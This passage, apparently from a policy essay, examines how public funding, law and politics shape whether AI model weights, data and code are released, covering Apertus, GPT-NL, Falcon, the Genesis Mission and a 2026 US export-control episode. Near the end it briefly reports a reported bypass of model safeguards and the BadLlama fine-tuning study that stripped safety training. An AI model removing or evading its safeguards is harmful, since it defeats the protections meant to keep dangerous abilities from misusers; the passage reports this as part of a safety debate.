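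The European Commission set a looser condition in its 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge. Four start-ups shared 8 million hours of supercomputer time, and the Commission expected them either to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. A developer could again satisfy the funder by publishing its findings without releasing the weights.

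Freedom-of-information laws are less useful to someone who wants a model. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but it exempts classified information and trade secrets, among other things. It also does not cover most grant recipients. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data a private grant recipient had produced and kept were not agency records. State laws cover state universities, but many of these laws protect unpublished research. Requesters can more easily obtain a public laboratory's contracts and spending records than its model weights.

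A Swiss law applies more directly to software. Since January 2024, it has required federal authorities to publish the source code of programs they develop for their own tasks, unless other people's rights or security reasons prevent it. Parliament wrote the law mainly for the central administration, not for universities.

Public institutions also have to justify their budgets, for example to parliamentary committees. A company can point to its sales, but a supercomputing centre that gives its work away needs other evidence that the money was well spent, such as papers, downloads and users. If it kept a model secret, it would have almost none of this evidence.

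### Public money can still lead to patents

Governments may even encourage the researchers they fund to own what they discover. The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money. They must report each invention to the agency that paid for the work, seek a patent and share royalties with the inventor. The government gets a free licence for its own use, and the university may license the invention exclusively to one company. The Act also allows agencies to withhold details of an invention from the public long enough for the university to file for a patent.

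Larry Page developed PageRank, the method Google's search engine originally used to order web pages, at Stanford University with support from the National Science Foundation. Stanford patented PageRank and licensed it exclusively to Google in return for shares, which it sold for about $336 million. Page and his Google co-founder, Sergey Brin, had also described the method in academic papers, so anyone could read how it worked, but the patent barred competitors from using it.

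*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models the bargaining between a scientist who wants to publish and a firm that loses some of its advantage when a discovery gets out. In the model, stronger patents can make the firm more willing to allow publication, because it no longer depends on secrecy to keep imitators away.

This compromise is harder to reach for AI training methods, which patents protect poorly. A university that wanted to earn money from its training recipe might have to keep it secret, as companies do. Bayh-Dole does not forbid keeping unpatented know-how secret, but academics who hid their best work would give up the credit their careers depend on.

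### Apertus and its predecessor

More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, the first large public experiment with an open language model, in 2021 and 2022 through a collaboration called BigScience. France gave them computing time worth about €3 million on its Jean Zay supercomputer. They published the model's 176 billion weights, the code and detailed descriptions of the data, under a licence that forbade certain harmful uses. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, credit BLOOM and similar projects on public computers with starting a wave of open work.

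Apertus is smaller than BLOOM, but its developers trained it on about 40 times as much text. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English.

The money was almost entirely public. EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, credits CSCS with more than 10 million hours of chip time on its Alps supercomputer, though this also covered research on more specialised models. The board that oversees Switzerland's federal institutes of technology also provided funding. Swisscom, a telephone company majority-owned by the Swiss state, was the most important outside partner. Electricity for the training alone cost more than a million francs, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from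 the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

At a guessed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 10 million chip-hours would cost $20 million. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than five hours. The larger Apertus model took about 6 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is around a third of the outside estimates for GPT-4.

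*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the project's technical report, lists what the team published, including the final weights, many earlier versions saved during training, the training code, the fine-tuning data, the tests and the scripts for rebuilding the pretraining data. The report also names about 100 people and lists 20 related research papers, on subjects from optimisation methods to language detection. The project served academic careers well because one training run gave many researchers something to publish.

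The team also described what went wrong, which a company would have good reason to keep private. Late in training, they switched to a less precise number format that made the run about 26 per cent faster. After about 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply, and they went back to the old format. A tight schedule also left them no time to test other learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for the 70-billion-parameter model, and they suspect the one they used was too low.

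Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives the first version of Apertus 89 points out of 100, tied for the highest score with models from the Allen Institute for AI and a university institute in Abu Dhabi. Apertus lost points only because some of its data require attribution. Nvidia, the highest-placed company, scored 83 with a Nemotron model, so a company with commercial reasons to be open can get close to the public developers.

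### Opt-outs and copyright

A developer that plans to publish its list of sources has to choose data it can defend in public. To train Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used only openly available data and removed the content of websites that had opted out of AI training. Website owners opt out by listing the automated programs that may not copy their site in a file called robots.txt. Other developers who follow these files usually check them only at the time of copying. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions to copies of the web going back to 2013, which removed about 8 per cent of their English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones.

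The protection has gaps. The team checked only the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text, and assumed they could use any site that had no such file. They did not ask authors for permission, although text that anyone can read online may still be under copyright. If someone had copied a novelist's book onto another website, she could not opt out through her own site.

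The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. They used a training objective called Goldfish, which skips a small share of the tokens when measuring the model's errors. The model is never trained to predict the skipped tokens, so it should fail to reproduce long passages exactly. To test this, the researchers added passages from out-of-copyright books to the training data, some of them 128 times, and found that the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall.

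They also cared about public legitimacy. They wrote an 11-article charter of principles for the model's behaviour and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. On average, 97 per cent of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The sample was small, and few people would object to a principle like "preventing harm", but most companies do not consult the public on such principles.

### Version 1.5

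On 24 July 2026 the three institutions released Apertus 1.5, which accepts images and audio and can reason before it answers. Public AI, the nonprofit that offers Apertus to users around the world, explains in its announcement *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the team continued training the first version, using 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion more for the large one.

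Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* has an Apache 2.0 licence, but its download page also requires users to share their contact details and accept a usage policy. The first version had such a policy too. In *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, users pointed out that under that policy, downloaders had to promise to cover any legal claims against ETH Zurich and EPFL that arose from their use of the model. One user added that anyone who got the model from someone else would have to follow only the Apache licence. Public universities evidently worry about lawsuits too, but they responded by adding legal terms rather than hiding their data.

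Open weights also make deletion requests hard to honour. If someone asks the team to remove their personal data, the team can filter the data out of the next version but cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. The team promises new weights at least twice a year and urges users to switch to them.

The new version was less thoroughly documented at first. The team released it without benchmark results or a technical report and promised both within weeks. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grade these summaries. AIAL gave the first version 93 per cent for transparency, the highest mark it had given by then. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the new one 54 per cent, because the team said it had used web crawlers but gave almost no details. The grade covers only the required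 summary, not everything the team published, but it suggests that public developers can fall behind on documentation when they add features.

### How good is Apertus?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first version with other models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives some of their results for the 70-billion-parameter model, the Allen Institute's fully open OLMo 2, which has fewer than half as many parameters, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, which is the same size.

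| Test (scores in per cent) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 |
| Common sense in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 |

Apertus came out ahead on common sense across many languages, but Llama did better even on questions about Switzerland. The team attributes Apertus's weak mathematics partly to its not having gone through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Most of the other models had gone through this stage.

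Stricter rules about data probably made Apertus weaker too. An AI developer in Singapore says in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) that truly open developers have to do without some data and that this makes their models worse. But a smaller OLMo 2 model, which is also fully open, beat Apertus on knowledge and mathematics, so openness alone cannot explain the difference.

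None of these models is near today's frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. ETH Zurich's Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It is meant to give organisations a model they can inspect and build on.

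Some organisations want that. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and journalists in Basel use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Ibrahim reports at least 70 known deployments and more than 4 million downloads in the first year, while Tan and colleagues count about 6 million downloads a month for one small Llama model. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for a service that answers citizens' questions. It found version 1.5 better than the first version but had not yet used either for a client. Liip's main complaint was that the model's answers strayed too often from the sources they were supposed to rely on.

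### Why public developers struggle to keep up

Pay is the most obvious handicap for public institutions. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, when Meta was offering some AI researchers packages worth many millions. Universities and national laboratories have more freedom than federal agencies, but none of them can match such offers. A public project can train excellent people and then lose them to the companies it was meant to be an alternative to. Taxpayers still get some benefit when this happens, since training specialists was one of the reasons for building Apertus.

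Public buyers also move slowly. CSCS announced the Alps supercomputer in April 2021 and inaugurated it in September 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built a data centre with about 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024. Tenders and audits protect public money, but a machine that takes three years to arrive may be a generation out of date before anyone trains a model on it.

Budgets can change with each government. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026, but laboratories had to plan for months without knowing their budgets. Governments also tend to divide the money. Tan and colleagues describe how European countries used public computers to build separate models for their own languages, which left no project with enough computing power for a frontier model. The largest current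 attempt to pool resources, OpenEuroLLM, brings together 20 institutions and has more than 10 million chip hours on four supercomputers, about as much computing time as the Swiss had. Tan and colleagues, who support the project, call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable".

Another weakness of the priority system is that researchers get credit for a new method, but hardly any for fixing faults, answering users or keeping a service running at night. BigScience was a workshop with an end date, and nobody built a regular series of better BLOOM models afterwards. The Apertus team has kept going, although its second release came ten months after the first. Schlag and his colleagues also lack the steady user feedback that companies use to improve their products. In September 2026 they arranged to get some from Proton, a Swiss privacy company, whose users can choose to share their reactions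 to its assistant Lumo (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)).

Supporters of public AI accept much of this. Tan and colleagues want governments to also pay for work after training, including further tuning and the computers that run models for users, because downloadable weights alone are of little use to most people. They call the worry about slow, badly run public projects valid, but reply that public institutions have also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. They point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, as proof that countries can run something large together. Public money can also support nonprofits and companies jointly owned by several countries, rather than civil servants. A free corporate model is a poor substitute for a public one if its owner can withhold the next version, as Meta did for much of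 2026.

Their examples do not fully answer the objection. Hubble reached orbit in 1990, years late and with a misshapen mirror that astronauts had to correct in 1993. Astronomers could wait because nobody else was about to launch a better telescope, but a language model released three years late has little chance of finding users.

Tan and colleagues' better example is LAION, a German nonprofit that trained image and audio models on public supercomputers. Its audio model, CLAP, was downloaded about 14 million times in one month in early 2026, more than twice as often as the Llama model they compare it with. LAION chose kinds of models that many researchers needed and that cost far less to train than a frontier language model. A public developer with a limited budget may do more good by training such models than by staying two years behind the leading companies.

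## Why governments and public institutions also keep secrets

The US Department of Energy gives free supercomputer time at Argonne National Laboratory to researchers who intend to publish. It also owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and keeps much of its work secret. Since the same department oversees both, public ownership alone cannot explain how open either is.

Public institutions rarely have sales to protect, but they have political reasons for secrecy. Their governments may want to stay ahead of other countries, favour national companies or avoid lawsuits, and their officials may want to avoid embarrassment. How strong these reasons are depends on the agency's mission. They are strong in a weapons laboratory, weak in a university, and somewhere in between for most public AI developers.

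### Knowledge that the law makes secret

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, US officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they can describe how its release would harm national security. They label it Confidential if they expect "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". A person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to read it. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear link to national security, so a university can normally publish a language model built with federal money.

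An official who classifies something also sets a date for its release, usually within 25 years, and nobody inside the agency has much reason to release it earlier. A classified method can therefore stay secret long after foreign laboratories have discovered it, whereas a company's secret loses most of its value once competitors catch up.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, instead of requiring an official to classify it first. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them and on using that material to generate power, except what the government has specifically released. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home, without ever seeing a secret document, would have produced Restricted Data.

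The courts have never settled whether the government can enforce this rule against a private citizen. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked it. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

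No comparable law covers AI, but the Act can apply to an AI model. If a weapons laboratory trained a model on bomb designs, someone with the weights might be able to extract the designs, so the laboratory would have to protect the weights as it protects the designs themselves. The government can also forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications, even if it never funded their work. It has had roughly 6,000 such orders in force in recent years.

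### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

The British intelligence agency GCHQ kept an important mathematical discovery secret for over two decades. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep a different one secret for decrypting them.

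Ellis had no practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. The receiver multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to find them from the product. A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear.

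In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States, along with a method like Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. It became known as RSA, after their initials, and later protected much of the internet's traffic. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

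Secrecy delayed the public's access to Cocks's method by about four years. That loss was fairly small because, luckily, outsiders were working on the same problem. GCHQ gained very little from its last twenty years of silence, when the method was already in textbooks.

Ellis explained the agency's attitude in an internal history he wrote in 1987. He wrote that most scientists want to publish first because their work becomes valuable when it spreads, but cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it. GCHQ's staff were as capable as their academic rivals and also had public salaries, but publishing worked against their organisation's mission, and they received no public credit for most of their careers.

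### What officials gain from secrecy

Max Weber, the German sociologist, thought officials would keep secrets even without a foreign enemy. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, he argued that a bureaucracy's power rests on its expertise and the facts in its files, so officials try to keep outsiders from learning what they know and intend. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military work need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond those areas. In his account, they resist parliamentary investigations because a badly informed parliament is easier to manage.

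Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, described officials' incentives to keep secrets in a 1999 lecture, *On Liberty, the Right to Know, and Public Discourse*. If an official hides the evidence behind a decision, critics will struggle to show that it was a mistake. When a policy fails, its author can say that things would have been worse without it. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to take part in a decision, because they first have to find out what it is about, which lobbyists can do more easily than ordinary voters. Officials can also trade what they know, for instance by giving a journalist a story in return for favorable coverage.

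Stiglitz concluded that information gathered at public expense belongs to the public, with exceptions such as personal privacy and wartime military operations. Defenders of confidentiality reply that officials need privacy to suggest bad ideas and change their minds. That is a fair reason to protect discussions about whether to release a model, but a much weaker reason to withhold the finished model's test scores.

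Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. The rule is hard to enforce because the people who could spot a violation often cannot see the document. Officials also risk much more by releasing too much than by releasing too little, since they can go to prison for leaking a secret but will probably face no consequences for classifying a harmless report. In 1971, Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that the people who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassing the government.

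The same incentives apply to a public AI developer. Suppose a ministry has spent $20 million on a model that performs badly, and publishing the model's scores would save other ministries from spending $5 million to test it. The public would gain from publication, but the official responsible would receive none of the savings and might lose the next grant.

### Falcon and the wish to build a national industry

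Governments that fund AI to build up an industry often want to keep some of the advantage at home. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, has published the weights of many of its Falcon models since 2023 but has changed the license terms several times.

Falcon's first licence (TII, 2023) required commercial users to pay royalties. The fee was 10 per cent on revenue above $1 million, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Falcon Ascends*. TII soon dropped the fee and adopted the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. By then Falcon had overtaken Meta's Llama at the top of Hugging Face's ranking of open models. In TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free*, the official Ebtesam Almazrouei linked the new licence to the institute's commitment to use technology to "unify humanity".

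TII became stricter again in September 2023 with the much larger Falcon 180B. Its licence, reproduced in TII (2024), lets anyone build the model into a product without paying, but a company that wants to sell direct access to the model through its own servers has to apply to TII and accept separate terms. Two months later, TII's parent council launched AI71, a company to sell services based on Falcon. Whatever TII's reasons for the hosting rule, it would have helped keep large cloud companies from undercutting such a business.

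TII left the hosting rule out of its licences from 2024. Its general licence, dated December 2024, was still on its website in March 2026. Users pay no royalties, and TII cannot revoke the copyright permission itself. But they must obey an acceptable use policy that TII can change at any time, even after they have downloaded the model. Anyone who publicly announces a model derived from Falcon must also state that it "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute".

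The licence also shows how much TII withholds. It defines a model's "source" form as including its training datasets, but specifies that TII initially provides each model "in Object form only", meaning the finished weights. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, a September 2025 entry in the European openness index, found similar gaps in Falcon-H1, a model family TII released that May. Anyone could download the weights, but the index found no training code and only a small sample of the pretraining data, and it did not count the licence as open.

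These terms suit a government that wants foreigners to use and recognise its models without learning exactly how to make them. TII has kept releasing models with a national purpose. In October 2026, *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a model that has learned the Emirati dialect and culture.

Another publicly funded developer in Abu Dhabi discloses much more. In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six models with their training data and code (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Both institutes ultimately depend on the same government, but this one is inside a university and publishes as universities do. The other belongs to a technology council that has companies to build, and its releases are more like Meta's.

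### GPT-NL and the cost of legal caution

The Dutch language model GPT-NL has a public purpose much like Apertus's, but its developers control who gets the weights. TNO, a public applied research organisation, has been building it since late 2023 with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The government provided €13.5 million.

As of November 2026, TNO's project page, *GPT‑NL*, describes the source code as open source and the weights as available under a "controlled licence". According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, organisations have to ask for the weights and pay towards running costs, because the public funder's subsidy terms require the project to recover them. TNO's February progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), promised professional licences and access for researchers in the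 second half of the year. The first five pilots all had public backers. The Dutch interior ministry paid for three, and TNO and the forensic institute ran the others.

Much of this caution comes from the training data. EU law lets developers train on text they can lawfully read unless its owner has opted out, and the Apertus team relied on that exception. GPT-NL's developers used only data for which they had explicit permission, according to *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) on the Dutch government's Digital Government site. That includes text whose licence already allows such use. Open Future's critical analysis, *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), says this approach follows the rules many copyright owners want rather than the rules that exist.

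The main Dutch news publishers supplied decades of archives without an upfront payment, on the condition that data contributors share half of the net licence revenue. If anyone could download GPT-NL for free, there would be little revenue to share. TNO also added technical measures to stop users from extracting licensed articles from the model, and someone with unrestricted access to the weights could try to remove those measures.

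The developers also want to be able to reach everyone who has a copy. At first they planned to let publishers withdraw their text at any time, but they could not retrain the model after every request or make sure that all customers had switched to the newest version. A publisher that leaves can now choose to have TNO try to block its content from the model's answers or keep paying it until a new version comes out. Under a controlled licence, TNO knows whom to notify when it releases that version. The Apertus team does not know who has downloaded its model, so it can only urge users to update.

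Copyright worries even led GPT-NL's developers to exclude Wikipedia, some of the best Dutch text available. Wikipedia's licence allows reuse but requires people who adapt its text to share the result on the same terms. The developers wanted to keep the right to restrict their model, and they feared that this condition might oblige them to release it as open source. Open Future considers the fear almost certainly unfounded.

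*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) accompanies the release of all the openly licensed text used in the first version of GPT-NL. For the licensed archives, the team decided to disclose only metadata, which describes the texts without reproducing them. Any developer that licenses newspapers will probably have to do the same, whether it is a company or a ministry.

Privacy law also affected the data. The team removed email addresses and telephone numbers and built filters to decide what to keep about public figures, according to *GPT-NL* (2026), an article by the Dutch privacy organisation Privacy First. The team also published its full assessment of the model's privacy risks. The developers acknowledged that this exposed them to criticism and said that was the purpose. The Dutch data protection authority later cited GPT-NL as an example, and its French counterpart adapted its guidance to the project's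 experience.

The team was less forthcoming about how well the model works. In the February report, the team's managers said that GPT-NL summarised text better than "ChatGPT-3". TNO had quietly put fuller results in a technical document in late 2025. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the forensic institute's part of the project until September 2025, analysed those results in June 2026. On each of four Dutch tests, GPT-NL lost to at least two of the three comparison models, none of which specialised in Dutch, and its score for factual knowledge was barely above guessing.

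Open Future then compared those results with Apertus, which did better on all four tests despite being a smaller model. Open Future blamed GPT-NL's restrictive data policy. Rijgersberg estimated that GPT-NL had learned from fewer than 55 billion tokens of Dutch, while a single public web collection contains more than 150 billion. But Apertus also had more training data overall and differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the policy. GPT-NL also had not yet had its final tuning, though Rijgersberg expected that to help only a little.

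This looks like Stiglitz's account of officials who hide mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Developers often withhold an unfinished model's scores, and a team that wanted to avoid all criticism would not have published its privacy assessment. The secrecy did not protect the project's reputation. Open Future observes that the secrecy made the model easy to dismiss, because nobody who had used it was describing its performance on the record.

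### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a national AI platform for science. *Executive Order 14363* (2025) calls this project the Genesis Mission and compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The department is to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data, train models for particular sciences and create AI agents that test hypotheses. It had until late August 2026, 270 days after the order, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one national problem, such as fusion energy or new materials.

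The American Science and Security Platform has the two purposes in its name. The order requires the energy secretary to run it in line with its "national security and competitiveness mission", including by following the rules on classification. Outside researchers must pass vetting to the "highest standards" before they can use the platform, and they must comply with export controls. In the United States, these controls can apply when a foreign colleague sees controlled technology, even inside an American laboratory.

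The order also protects intellectual property. The secretary must set policies on who owns and licenses what the programme produces, including discoveries that AI makes, and on how to protect trade secrets. The order neither requires the department to publish its models' weights, code or training data nor forbids it from doing so, and the secretary must report to the president each year on scientific publications, prototypes and commercial uses. Partnerships are supposed to "maximize public benefit", but the order lets officials decide how.

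Companies bring their own secrets into the programme. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The order suggests cooperative research and development agreements as one way to work with such partners. Under these agreements, federal law lets a laboratory withhold commercially valuable results of the joint work from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years. A public laboratory can therefore withhold a result for as long as a company would want, or longer.

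The Genesis Mission will probably be open in some fields and closed in others. A climate model has little military use, and scientists at Argonne will want to publish papers on it. A model trained on data from nuclear tests could never go on Hugging Face. Biotechnology, one of the order's priority areas, is harder to predict, because the same model could help design a vaccine or a weapon.

### A state laboratory in China that publishes weights

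Political motives can also favour openness. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city and national governments, publishes the weights of its InternLM and Intern-S1 models. Companies could use its first models commercially for free, but they had to apply for permission. The laboratory later switched to the Apache 2.0 licence. In July 2025 it used the same licence to release Intern-S1, a model for scientific work with about 240 billion weights. It has also published training tools and some large datasets, but not everything that went into its models.

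China's government has reasons to want its labs to release open models. Krikorian argues that Washington treats AI as a security asset to guard, while Beijing uses open models to spread Chinese technology through foreign markets. A foreign company that builds on a Chinese model may later buy Chinese services, and its engineers learn Chinese tools. In that case, the lab serves national policy by releasing its weights, much as Alibaba's releases serve its cloud business.

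This openness lasts only as long as the policy does. In 2024 China widened its state secrets law to require agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. *The Information* reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the authorities worried about leaks. If the report is accurate, Chinese officials let foreigners have the weights of a private company's models but tried to keep its researchers' knowledge in China. They may value knowledge of how to build the models more than the weights, as the leading American companies seem to.

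### One model and three agencies

An agency with an industrial mission weighs the same things as a university, namely savings for others (S), credit (C), misuse (M) and security costs (N). It has one more cost to consider, the advantage that national companies would lose if foreigners got the model too. Call it A. Such an agency will release the model when

S + C > M + N + A

An agency's mission also affects how much of S it counts. The table shows how three agencies in the same country might judge the release of the university model from the earlier example, assuming that nine tenths of the teams it would help are abroad.

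| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | University | Industry ministry | Defence laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings that the agency counts (S) | +50 | +5 | +5 |
| Credit (C) | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Expected harm from misuse (M) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Security cost (N) | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Advantage lost by national companies (A) | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Net value of release | +45 | −15 | −35 |

All three agencies are public, and none of them sells anything. The ministry's decision is the easiest to change. If it believed that foreign users would bring the country $20 million in trade and influence, the net value of publishing would rise from −$15 million to +$5 million, and it would publish. Krikorian attributes roughly this reasoning to Beijing. The defence laboratory is unlikely to look for such benefits, and it would need far larger ones to publish.

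### How Washington made a company withdraw its models

A government can also restrict models it neither owns nor paid for. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported its Fable and Mythos models or gave access to any foreigner anywhere in the world, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

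Press reports traced the letter to a warning from another American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Only ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that relied on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government.

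The department lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). By the next day Anthropic had restored access worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

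The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had tried to control models' weights before, but never a model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count as an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think it had that power. One of the two regulations the letter was based on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreigner. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

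The lawyers also thought that the government had a factual basis for concern, given what the models could reportedly do. Outsiders found it hard to judge the decision further because the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the action and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if the danger was real, Stiglitz warned about decisions like this, made through an unpublished order without formal review by other agencies.

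The episode also shows how much a government's power over release depends on a company's own secrecy. Anthropic could switch its models off because it alone held the weights. US export rules generally exempt published technology and software, and if the weights had been public, no letter could have deleted the copies on foreign computers. Krikorian makes the related point that revoking access stops only a lab's own customers, not people who have downloaded another model. The US government has little power over the companies behind many of the strongest open models, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

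Foreign governments noticed how suddenly their citizens had lost access. Open Future reports that the withdrawal of Fable set off a new debate in the Netherlands about dependence on American AI. Some commentators responded by attacking GPT-NL, the country's main attempt at an alternative, which the public still could not download.

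## Safety as a reason to withhold, and what developers reveal about risk

Two months before the US government restricted Mythos and Fable, Anthropic refused to put Mythos on general sale, saying criminals could use it to attack software. The company's motive is hard to judge, because a developer that fears misuse and one that only wants to sell access will both keep the weights secret.

The safety and commercial motives for withholding a model tend to strengthen together, since a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is both dangerous and valuable.

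### The case for keeping weights closed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". His reasoning, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, is that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer cut off a user, update the safeguards or prevent misuse.

Monitoring matters because each question in a dangerous project can look harmless on its own. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for patterns across an account's requests and close the account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Anthropic could not have seen those requests if the people making them had been running a downloaded model.

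Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues trained Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model further for less than $200 and undid most of its safety training without damaging its general abilities. Classifiers like the ones Anthropic runs around Fable give no protection once a model is downloaded, because they are separate programs that the user can leave out.

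A developer that wrongly withholds a harmless model can still release it later, but it cannot take back a dangerous model it has already published. This matters most for abilities that nobody discovers until after release.

### The case for publishing them

Supporters of open weights reply that closing one model protects the public only if people cannot do the same harm without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, defines the marginal risk of a release as the danger it adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine, existing software and other models. The paper found that studies of misuse had rarely made this comparison. The argument applies well to a model no better than the two million that anyone can already download from Hugging Face, but much less to the first model with a new and dangerous ability.

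Publication also lets more people look for faults. Outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows, and the developer can withdraw permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Defenders need good models too. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to look for flaws in its own software, without sending the code to anyone or asking permission. If only one company has the best tool for this, that company decides whose systems are protected first. A government can also take the tool away from everyone through that one company, as the US government did in June.

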